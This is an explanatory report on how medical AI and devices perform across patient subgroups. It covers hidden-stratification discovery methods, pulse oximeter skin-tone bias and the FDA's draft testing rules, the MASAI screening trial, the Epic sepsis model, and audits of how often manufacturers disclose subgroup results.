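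Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected that other differences between the groups could be responsible. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography study, separated such factors by considering race, age, breast density and imaging features together. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for the other factors. Race and breast density had no significant association with misses. Reporting performance by race alone would therefore have left out architectural distortion, the characteristic that mattered most for misses.

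Large gaps have persisted in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text, and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 members, so small sample sizes cannot explain the gap, but differences in disease rates and label errors might.

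### How an algorithm forms groups

Discovery methods use the images to look for subgroups that nobody has recorded, such as patients with a drain or a pacemaker. *No Subclass Left Behind (2020)* introduced GEORGE, an early method that estimates subclasses by clustering the features inside a trained model.

A more recent version comes from Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025. They simplified an existing method called DOMINO, which works as follows:

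1. A separate, general-purpose image model converts each scan into a long list of numbers, so that scans with similar visual features get similar numbers. The researchers used CLIP, whose makers trained it on ordinary pictures and captions.
2. A standard statistical technique shortens the list, keeping the combinations of numbers that vary most between scans.
3. The algorithm adds the prediction that the medical model under test made for each scan.
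4. It then treats the scans as points scattered in clouds and finds the 15 clouds that fit them best. A setting chosen by the researchers determines how much the medical model's predictions count compared with the scan's appearance.
5. Each scan in a separate test set joins the cloud it most probably belongs to, and the researchers calculate accuracy for each group.

The algorithm doesn't need diagnoses to form the groups, so a hospital could apply it to unlabelled scans. The hospital would still need correct diagnoses to measure how well the model performs in each group.

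On chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. On photographs of skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the model was right only 5% of the time. Even if the model missed all 17 cancers, it must have wrongly flagged more than 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. Errors like these would lead to more unnecessary referrals than missed cancers.

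In the fourth step, giving more weight to the medical model's predictions widens the gaps between groups, but past a certain point the members of each group have less in common. In the extreme case, an algorithm would sort patients by the model's score alone. The highest-scoring group would then have a sensitivity of 100% and the lowest-scoring group 0%, even if nothing else distinguished their members. A wide gap alone is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found a real subgroup.

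### How to check that a group is real

To test whether the method could find a known subgroup, the same researchers added a fake hospital tag to some chest X-rays and bright vertical lines to others, mostly on images with the disease, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The discovery method, run without information about either mark, separated the images by combination of marks and recovered the large differences in accuracy that the marks had caused. But an added mark is much more obvious than most real differences between patients, so this only shows that the method works in an easy case.

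In their later study of the enlarged-heart model, Bissoto and colleagues discovered 15 groups in one set of 22,263 images and measured performance on another set of 22,281, so that chance patterns in the first set would not inflate the results. They compared each group with all the images outside it and adjusted for the number of comparisons. Sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of the 15 discovered groups and in 6 of 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex or type of image.

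The AUC differed significantly in only one discovered group, the one in which the model flagged almost everyone. This suggests that many of the gaps arise because a group's scores lie mostly above or below the threshold, rather than because the model ranks its members badly. High scores were also the main trait that members of that one group shared.

The researchers then looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common in each group. The groups were most strongly associated with the direction and angle of the X-ray, and five were mildly associated with sex. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was 10%, with a margin of error of 10 points. A hospital could use that description to have a specialist review such patients' scans. Other groups had no clear description. Tubes and other devices were common in two groups with sensitivities of 39% and 15%,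 and nothing in the records explained the difference.

Looking at the images can reveal features that the dataset does not list. The researchers repeatedly saw one such feature, pacemakers, in the group with the second-lowest accuracy. They retrained the model to do better on that group and tested it on 200 images that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. Average accuracy across sick and healthy patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the improvement could be chance, but the experiment does test whether pacemakers help explain the low accuracy.

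Repeating the search with different image features also helps. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a model trained on medical images and text, the gaps were about as wide, but many of the groups changed. Four were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. The pacemaker group and the group with very high scores appeared both times, which makes them more credible than groups that appeared once.

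### Good on average at a new hospital

A hospital choosing between products may assume that the one with the best results elsewhere will also be the best for its own patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,800 chest X-ray models in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained the models on images from four sources to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then ran them on 71,433 images from a fifth source. Models with higher accuracy on the original sources usually had higher accuracy on the new one. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

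The researchers then searched for a set of new images on which the relationship was reversed. They recorded which models had classified each image correctly, and an algorithm chose images to make the correlation as negative as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which models that had done better on the original data tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60).

An algorithm that searches for a strange result may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues calculated the correlation on models that had not been used to choose the images. The correlation was still reversed, even when those models had a different kind of architecture. It stayed positive on randomly chosen images and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones. The selected images differed from the full set in patients' sex and race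 and in how often tubes and other devices appeared. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain diseases of the lining of the lungs or with a widened central chest.

These checks show that the pattern extends to new models, but every check used the same 55,000 images, so it may not extend to new ones. A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose. The overall relationship stayed positive, so, roughly speaking, the better models must have gained accuracy on the other 16,433 images at more than three times the rate they lost it on the 55,000. The losses may therefore have been fairly small per patient, even though they affected most patients.

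Publicity for the study made a stronger claim than the paper did. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper reports a tendency across many models, which does not mean that the top model came last. A hospital that bought the model with the best results elsewhere would still probably get one of the better models for its patients overall, but it could not assume the same for each group of patients.

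### From errors to harm

None of these experiments tracked patient outcomes. In a post on The Health Care Blog, Oakden-Rayner suggested that hidden stratification could explain why medical AI does well in tests but disappoints in practice. Experiments on stored images can make that explanation plausible but cannot test it, because the models' results never reached the people treating those patients.

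The labels in public chest X-ray datasets make harm especially hard to judge. If a label comes from a radiologist's report, a radiologist had already seen the pneumothorax that the model missed. If a hospital used the model for triage, the radiologist would probably still find it, but later. If the hospital used the model to clear scans without a human reading, the same miss could leave the patient untreated. The most dangerous cases may be those that both the radiologist and the model missed, which are scored as correct because the model's output matches the label.

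Staff may also change how they work once they have the software, and an AUC of 0.77 does not show how. A radiologist who trusts it might look less carefully at scans it doesn't flag, which would make its misses more harmful. Or the radiologist might learn that it struggles when there is no drain and check those scans first.

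## Studies of devices in clinical use

Studies of devices in use can show whether a weak result in one subgroup affects patients. Few AI devices have registered trials of any kind, so the best-documented example is the pulse oximeter, an older device that contains no AI. For years the FDA judged its accuracy by a single error figure pooled across all volunteers. Hospital records later showed that oximeters miss low oxygen levels more often in Black patients than in white patients.

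### How a pulse oximeter works

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped onto a fingertip, estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the amount of light that gets through varies with the pulse. The device measures this variation for red and infrared light and converts the ratio of the two into a saturation.

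The conversion relies on a calibration curve, which manufacturers work out from measurements on volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device corrects for this imperfectly. It uses only the part of the absorption that varies with the heartbeat, which in theory excludes the pigment's effect because the pigment absorbs a constant amount. Laboratory studies suggest that some oximeters perform differently on light and dark skin, especially when blood oxygen is low.

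To check a reading, staff draw blood from an artery and analyse it in a machine called a CO-oximeter. This is slower and more painful than a finger clip, so doctors do it only for some patients.

### One error figure for everyone

Manufacturers test an oximeter by lowering the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe and comparing the device's readings with blood samples taken at the same time. They summarise the errors as the accuracy root mean square, or Arms. To calculate it, they square the difference between each reading and its blood sample, average the squares over all volunteers and take the square root. The FDA wrote in a 2023 discussion paper that recently cleared oximeters typically have an Arms of 2 to 3%. About two-thirds of their readings in testing were therefore within 2 or 3 percentage points of the blood value, and about 95% were within 4 to 6.

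Squaring removes the sign of each error, so a reading 3 points too high counts the same as one 3 points too low. A falsely high reading is usually more dangerous for patients because it can hide a shortage of oxygen.

In its 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters, the FDA recommended testing at least 10 healthy people and collecting at least 200 pairs of oximeter readings and blood values. At least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", but the testing advice gave no scale for judging this. The typical limit on root-mean-square error (Arms) was 3% for finger clips and 3.5% for some other sensors. The FDA also wanted labels to report accuracy separately for high, middle and low oxygen saturations, but it did not ask for separate figures by skin tone.

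A hypothetical oximeter shows how large an error this test could miss. Suppose eight volunteers have light skin and two have dark skin, and each supplies the same number of readings. On light skin, the readings are right on average and have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the mean squared error is 4. On dark skin, the standard deviation is the same but the readings average 4 points too high, so the mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. The pooled Arms is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = 2.7%, which is within the 3% limit, but the Arms for the dark-skinned volunteers alone is 4.5%. Readings on dark skin could average up to 5 points too high before the pooled Arms exceeded the limit.

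Separate results from such a small test would not have settled much either, because 20 readings from each of two people still describe only two people, whose fingers and circulation may be unusual. Some companies may not have done even that much. Sleep Review, reporting on an analysis by Ferryman and colleagues, stated in its headline that few manufacturers test oximeters for skin tone bias. It also noted that clinicians had been describing false readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s.

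### Hidden low oxygen

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan looked for these errors in the records of adults receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital from January to July 2020, and of intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They matched each oximeter reading with an arterial blood test taken within 10 minutes of it. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which most staff would find reassuring, they counted cases of occult (hidden) hypoxaemia, where the true saturation was below 88%.

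| | Black patients | White patients | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 187 of 3,527 (5.3%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 706 of 9,734 (7.3%) |

The last column combines the two groups. A Michigan doctor who knew only the overall rate of 5.3% would have underestimated the risk for a Black patient by more than half.

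The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In Michigan, the 95% confidence interval was 8.5% to 16.0% for Black patients and 2.7% to 4.7% for white patients. Adjusting for age, sex and cardiovascular function barely changed the rates.

The rates also depend on how common low oxygen was in each group. If it was more common among the Black patients, their rate would have been higher even with an oximeter that worked equally well for everyone. The AUC for detecting a saturation below 88% is less affected by this. It was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients, a statistically significant difference, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to differences in illness.

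Other weaknesses come from using routine records. A patient's oxygen level can change in 10 minutes, and recorded race is only a rough guide to skin colour. Every patient in the study had a blood test, which doctors are more likely to order when they suspect trouble. The study would therefore miss patients who weren't tested because falsely normal readings made them seem well.

Larger studies found a disparity in the same direction. NEJM Clinician summarised one that covered more than 128,000 pairs of measurements from over 26,000 surgical and intensive care patients at three American academic centres. Black patients were significantly more likely to have hidden hypoxaemia, even after adjustment for other differences.

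The gap was smaller on general wards in the US veterans' health system. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, the true saturation was below 88% in about 20% of measurements from Black patients and 16% of those from white patients. Both rates were high, so much of the disagreement probably had causes other than skin colour, such as poor circulation or the delay between the two measurements. A hospital that relied on the Michigan ratio of three to one would overestimate the difference on wards like these.

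### Effects on treatment

A wrong reading harms a patient only if it changes what staff do. Researchers could study this during the Covid-19 pandemic because hospitals used oxygen thresholds to decide who should receive certain drugs.

In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the oximeter's error in patients who had blood tests and used the results to predict the true oxygen saturation of patients who had only oximeter readings. By this estimate, 1,903 patients fell to the treatment threshold of 94% without their oximeters showing it at the time. For 451 of them, more than half of whom were Black, the oximeter never showed it. Among the others, the median delay was one hour longer for Black patients than for white patients. These findings depend on the prediction being right for patients who never had a blood test.

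Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect on oxygen treatment in intensive care records from Boston (*Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2022). Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less supplemental oxygen than white patients. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the errors in the readings, which suggests that staff were responding to the number on the screen.

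It is much harder to show that anyone died as a result. In one large study, patients with and without hidden hypoxaemia had similar organ failure scores at their first blood test, but those with the condition later developed more organ failure and were more likely to die in hospital. The false readings may have delayed their treatment. But poor circulation, a sign of serious illness, can also make an oximeter inaccurate, so the same underlying problem could have caused both the false readings and the deaths.

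A follow-up by Fawzy and colleagues (2023), *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry in Patients Hospitalized With COVID-19*, examined patients whose oximeters read too high to show that they needed treatment. These patients received Covid-19 drugs somewhat later and returned to hospital more often, but they did not die in hospital more often or stay longer. The effects were similar across racial groups. A false reading seems to harm patients equally regardless of race, but Black patients get false readings more often.

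None of these studies randomly assigned patients to an accurate or an inaccurate oximeter. They give good evidence that readings differ between groups, fair evidence that treatment is sometimes late, and weak evidence about deaths.

### The FDA's proposed test

The FDA warned about the limits of oximeters in February 2021 and held two meetings of outside advisers, in 2022 and 2024. The 2022 panel agreed that oximeters performed differently on dark and light skin, but thought that low blood flow and other factors explained part of the gap. The agency funded prospective studies in adults and children that measure skin colour directly instead of using race as a substitute.

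The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that the agency issued that January, would replace the 2013 guidance.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings and blood values | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2 people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
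| Measurement of skin tone | No scale | Monk scale and a colour-measuring instrument |
| Overall Arms | 3% or 3.5%, depending on the sensor | Below 3% |
| Largest average difference between skin tones | No limit | 1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on oxygen level |

Under the draft, a tester first compares each volunteer's forehead with the ten colours of the Monk Skin Tone scale. The volunteers fall into three groups (tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), each with at least a quarter of the total. People can disagree about a colour match, so the tester also takes an instrument reading and converts it into an angle, the individual typology angle (ITA). The formula uses the skin's lightness, L\*, and its position on a scale from blue to yellow, b\*:

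ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*), in degrees

Darker skin has a lower angle. The angle calculated from the printed colour is about 83° for Monk tone 1, −55° for tone 8 and −84° for tone 10. At least half the volunteers in the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower, so a company could not fill that group with people whose skin an assessor had judged darker than it was.

The acceptance test compares bias, which is the average amount by which the oximeter reads too high or too low. The difference in bias between any two of the three groups must be less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same limits apply to the difference in bias across a 100-degree change in ITA, measured where the sensor's light enters the skin. The whole 95% confidence interval for each difference must be within the limit, so a company cannot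 pass with a lucky estimate from too few people. The hypothetical oximeter with a 4-point bias on dark skin would fail at every oxygen level.

A device could pass testing and still give misleading readings more often for patients with dark skin. Suppose an oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and average 1.4 points higher on dark skin than on light. For patients whose true saturation is 87%, it would show 92% or more about 2% of the time on light skin and 7% on dark skin. A small shift in the average can more than triple the number of seriously wrong readings because they lie at the edge of the distribution. In a real test, the difference would usually have to be somewhat smaller than 1.4 points for the confidence interval to fit within the limit, but the same arithmetic applies.

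The volunteers are also healthy, and the test excludes anyone with uneven skin tone at the forehead or the sensor site. Hospital patients may be cold, moving or in shock. The FDA therefore suggests that makers of oximeters already on sale gather either laboratory results or real-world results, such as hospital data, by skin tone and submit them in a new 510(k). If only the labelling has changed, the agency generally intends to finish its review within 30 days.

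The draft covers public reporting as well as analysis for the regulator. The labelling of a prescription oximeter would give the bias in each of the three groups, with its confidence interval. A device that passed could carry a statement on its packaging, and the FDA would keep a public list of such devices. Hospitals could compare how products perform across skin tones without asking each company. A reviewer for Public Citizen, an American consumer group, concluded that the draft generally strengthened the standards for new oximeters.

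Guidance does not bind manufacturers, however, and the FDA had not finalized its oximeter guidance by early December 2026, almost six years after the safety warning. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the guidance under a new title. On 1 October 2026 the agency put its completion on the second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which, Taylor explains, holds documents that the FDA will publish if resources permit.

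### What new oximeters report

Some manufacturers have begun to advertise results by skin tone anyway. In July 2026 Philips announced that the FDA had cleared a new finger clip. The company claims an overall Arms of 1.6% and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at saturations from 85% to 100% (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*).

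That difference is well inside the draft's limit of 1.5 points if it is a difference in bias. A difference in Arms would be less useful, because two groups can have the same Arms when the device reads too high in one and too low in the other. The claim also leaves out saturations below 85%, where laboratory studies have found the larger differences, and it compares two skin groups, while the draft has three.

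Medtronic gives less detail about its system, which the FDA cleared a month earlier. The company says that its studies included people across the full range of skin tones and that its signal processing supports more consistent readings, but the main text of the announcement gives no result for any skin tone. A buyer would have to look for one in the labelling or ask the company. Medtronic also mentions that the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of its oximeter standard in 2026, as regulators and standards bodies were paying more attention to defined skin tone groups. Manufacturers may therefore have a reason to collect results by skin tone before the FDA finishes its own guidance.

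Masimo, another large manufacturer, reported in October 2025 that its oximeter had an Arms of 1.47% in 49 intensive care patients, with 41 pairs of measurements from patients with dark skin and 39 from patients with light skin. Medical Economics (2025) described the difference between the groups as not meaningful and noted that the 50 patients enrolled were the first of a planned 502.

This result is encouraging about the average error, since nearly 40% of the measurements came from patients with poor blood flow, but it cannot show that dangerous misses are equally rare in both groups. Even if all 80 readings had been between 92% and 96%, the Michigan rates would predict only about five cases of hidden hypoxaemia in the dark-skinned group and one or two in the light-skinned group. With so few cases, a threefold difference could easily go unnoticed.

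### AI in breast screening

The strongest field evidence for an AI device comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. They followed about 106,000 women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, including those that screening missed. The counts below combine their figures with those for cancers found at screening, which Hernström, Josefsson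 and colleagues published in 2025.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancers | 270 of 345 (78%) | 217 of 306 (71%) |
| Sensitivity, in situ cancers | 68 of 75 (91%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The overall gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue. Sensitivity for in situ cancers, which have not spread, was about the same with and without AI.

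This is the opposite of the hypothetical rare-cancer example, in which the average improved even though more cancers of the dangerous type were missed. Interval cancers of the more aggressive biological types were also less common with AI (43, compared with 59 without it). By a rough calculation, though, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if AI made no difference.

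Gommers and colleagues reported that the gain in sensitivity was broadly consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. A trial large enough to measure an overall effect may still be too small to measure it in each subgroup. If a density category contained a quarter of the cancers, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 12 points, almost twice the gain. The subgroup results are reassuring mainly because none was clearly worse, but they cannot establish that every group benefited.

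The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit of screening with AI. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, so most of the additional cancers would either have surfaced after more than two years or never have caused symptoms. Finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms raises the measured sensitivity without helping the women. The fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit, but it was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

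Because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, the researchers can attribute the overall differences to the new procedure, but not to the software alone. The procedure also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they knew when they read it. A screening service that used the same software to replace radiologists for mammograms with low scores could get different results, including for women with dense breasts.

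The trial has no results for some subgroups, because the researchers did not record race or ethnicity and the screening centres used only one type of mammography machine. A hospital with a different type of machine could use the trial, with caution, to estimate the effect for women over 60, but it would have no direct evidence about how the AI performs on its own machines.

### A sepsis alert at different hospitals

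The evidence is less reassuring for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis score into its system, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the score. The company had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

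An alert can help most when staff have not yet noticed that a patient has sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Most of the others it flagged were already receiving treatment.

A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), separated predictions by how much the staff already knew. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the entire hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture to test for infection.

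The explanation is probably similar to that for the chest drains in the pneumothorax images. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and starts drugs, and the model calculates its score from a record that includes those orders. The model can then do well on average by detecting the doctor's suspicion. Results by age or sex would not have exposed this, because the important division is between patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis and those they did not.

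Performance also varied between sites. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one American network in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*. The sepsis model tended to do worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those whose patients had more cancer and other long-term illnesses. With only nine hospitals, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the patients from that of each hospital's habits, such as how promptly staff order tests and how they record them.

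An alert's accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff start acting on it. Suppose the software correctly warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, and a nurse gives antibiotics early enough to prevent it. The record will show an alert and no sepsis, which counts as a false alarm. If nurses respond faster on one ward than on another, the software will appear less accurate on the ward where it does more good. A hospital can avoid this by running the software for a while without showing staff the alerts, then comparing its predictions with what happens. This measures accuracy in each subgroup, but not whether the alerts help. The hospital can measure that only by comparing patients whose staff see the alerts with patients whose staff do not.

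## Audits of what manufacturers disclose

Few hospitals can run such a comparison before they buy, so most depend on what the manufacturer has published. Since 2021, several research teams have reviewed large numbers of manufacturers' documents to see how often they include information about patient subgroups.

The teams counted both demographics, which show who was in the test, and subgroup performance, which shows how the device did in each group. Milvue's public summary gives only demographics, while Qure.ai's gives an AUC for each sex. A hospital can use demographics to judge whether the test patients resembled its own, but not whether the software misses more pneumothoraces in women than in men.

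### Nine reviews compared

Six of the reviews used the FDA's public summaries. The earliest, *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), covered 130 devices. Two teams then separately reviewed almost the same list of about 690 devices, in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices.

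*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, by Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), covers only devices from 2024. The most recent audit is *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* by Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), who searched the summaries for evidence of six qualities of trustworthy AI, including fairness. The evidence for fairness was usually subgroup results.

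The other three reviews used different documents. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers journal articles that tested commercial radiology products. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers package inserts, the product information that Japanese law requires. Lunde and colleagues' census of registered trials (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) recorded which trials included a subgroup analysis.

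In the table, a dash means that the team did not count that kind of information separately.

| Review | Documents and period | Number | Demographics | Subgroup performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | FDA summaries, 2015–2020 | 130 devices | — | By demographic subgroup: 17 (13%) |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | 692 devices | Any: 153 (22.1%). Race or ethnicity: 25 (3.6%) | — |
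| Lin and colleagues | FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | 691 devices | Racial or ethnic makeup: 31 (4.5%) | By sex, age, race or another factor: 60 (8.7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | FDA summaries, up to August 2024 | 903 devices, 505 with a clinical performance study | Information by sex: 145 of 505 (28.7%). By age: 117 of 505 (23.2%) | — |
| Almarie and colleagues | FDA summaries, 2024 | 168 devices | Sex: 73 (43.5%). Race or ethnicity: 26 (15.5%) | — |
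| Salih and colleagues | FDA summaries, 2021–2025 | 1,105 summaries, 519 kept after screening | — | Subgroup results or other evidence of fairness: 130 of 519 (25.0%) |
| Walston and colleagues | Journal articles, 2010–2024 | 545 studies of 252 products | Patient numbers by sex, age group or race: 392 (72%) | Results for at least two such groups: 83 (15%), of which 77 also gave patient numbers |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Japanese package inserts, approvals up to 2024 | 20 products | Age, sex and ethnicity or nationality together: 0 | By age, sex or ethnicity: 0. By scanner maker: 3 |
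| Lunde and colleagues | Trial registrations and publications, up to December 2025 | 34 trials, from 1,357 devices | — | Any subgroup analysis: 9 of 34 (26.5%) |

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. Two teams read nearly the same set of about 690 summaries, and the share of devices for which manufacturers disclosed something about patient groups was 22.1%, 8.7%, 4.5% or 3.6%, depending on the definition.

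Some headline figures are described more broadly than the data support. Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that 95.5% of devices did not report demographics. The 31 devices that did are those that gave the proportion of patients from racial or ethnic minorities. The same paper counts 49 devices that gave results by sex, so "demographics" here must mean racial makeup. Almarie and colleagues similarly report in their abstract that 15.5% of devices provided demographic data, but 77 of the 168 summaries (45.8%) gave the patients' sex, race or both.

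The often-quoted 3.6% from Muralidharan and colleagues includes any summary that mentioned the race or ethnicity of "tested or intended users", so some of these 25 summaries may describe only the intended users. Their discussion section gives the figure as 14.5%, which does not match their count.

The percentages also depend on which devices or summaries are counted. Windecker and colleagues' figures of 28.7% for sex and 23.2% for age are shares of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study. As shares of all 903 devices, they fall to 16% and 13%. Salih and colleagues removed 586 summaries that contained no evidence on any of their six qualities. If none of those had subgroup results, about 12% of all the summaries had evidence of fairness, compared with 25% of those that remained. Their initial keyword search included "bias" and "fairness" but not "sex", "age" or "subgroup", so it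 could have missed a summary that only gave a table of results for men and women. To guard against this, they also read summaries in which the search had found nothing.

According to their methods, Windecker and colleagues recorded whether a summary gave baseline demographics for all patients and for subgroups by sex and age. Their figures are easy to misread as performance results, but a summary could apparently meet that description without including the device's results for women. Lin and colleagues did look for separate results, and found them by sex for only 7% of devices.

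Lin and colleagues found an overall sensitivity in only 166 of the 691 summaries, and a company that does not publish sensitivity for all patients is unlikely to publish it for women. Some devices on the FDA's list have no sensitivity to report because they do not diagnose anything, such as software that helps staff capture a better image. Results by sex would also be pointless for the 49 devices that Muralidharan and colleagues identified as exclusively for women or exclusively for men. A percentage of all devices therefore makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. But even if all 60 devices with subgroup results were among the 166 with a published sensitivity, nearly two-thirds of the 166 would have no result for any group.

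### Whether reporting is improving

Comparing audits by different teams is a poor way to measure the trend in reporting. Wu and colleagues found subgroup performance for 17 of 130 devices authorised before 2021. Lin and colleagues found it for 11 of 437 early devices, although their longer list should include nearly all of the same products. The two teams must have applied different standards, so the difference between the 13% in the earlier audit and the 8.7% in the later one is not evidence that reporting declined.

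Comparing years is safer within one audit, where the same people applied the same criteria. Lin and colleagues found separate results for 2.5% of devices from before 2021 and 19.3% (49 of 254) of later ones. The later group is too small to include all devices from 2021, so the cut-off probably fell late in that year. Salih and colleagues found evidence of fairness in 12.8% of the summaries they kept for 2021 and 33.5% of those they kept for 2025. This increase is harder to interpret because their screening may have removed a different share of summaries each year.

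Demographic reporting also seems to have improved. Almarie and colleagues compare their 2024 figure of 15.5% for race or ethnicity with the earlier 3.6%. Different teams produced the two figures, but the gap is large and both teams looked for roughly the same information in the same kind of document.

Disclosure in FDA summaries has improved, but most devices still have no public subgroup results. The agency's 2021 call for more transparency and closer attention to bias may have encouraged companies to publish more, though none of the audits can show this.

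Subgroup reporting has not clearly become more common in journal articles. Walston and colleagues estimated that the odds of a study giving subgroup results rose by 4% per publication year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. A 13% annual rise would more than triple the odds in a decade, so the data do not rule out a substantial improvement, although Walston and colleagues conclude that reporting has not become more common.

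### Journal articles and trials

Journal articles usually describe the patients studied, but few give results for each subgroup. Walston and colleagues found the numbers of men and women in 366 of 545 studies, but only 59 of those 366 gave results for each sex. Nine of the 545 gave results by race or ethnicity. Of the 67 studies with results by age, 27 did not give the number of patients in each age group, so readers cannot work out how precise those results are.

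Coverage is very uneven between products. The 77 studies that gave both patient numbers and results concern 52 of the 252 products, and the other 200 have no such study. By contrast, Lunit Insight CXR had 34 published studies, 16 of which included results for some subgroup. The FDA cleared newer tools from Qure.ai and Milvue by comparing them with a predicate, the triage version of Lunit Insight CXR. A hospital could learn a fair amount about the older product from journals and still know little about the newer ones.

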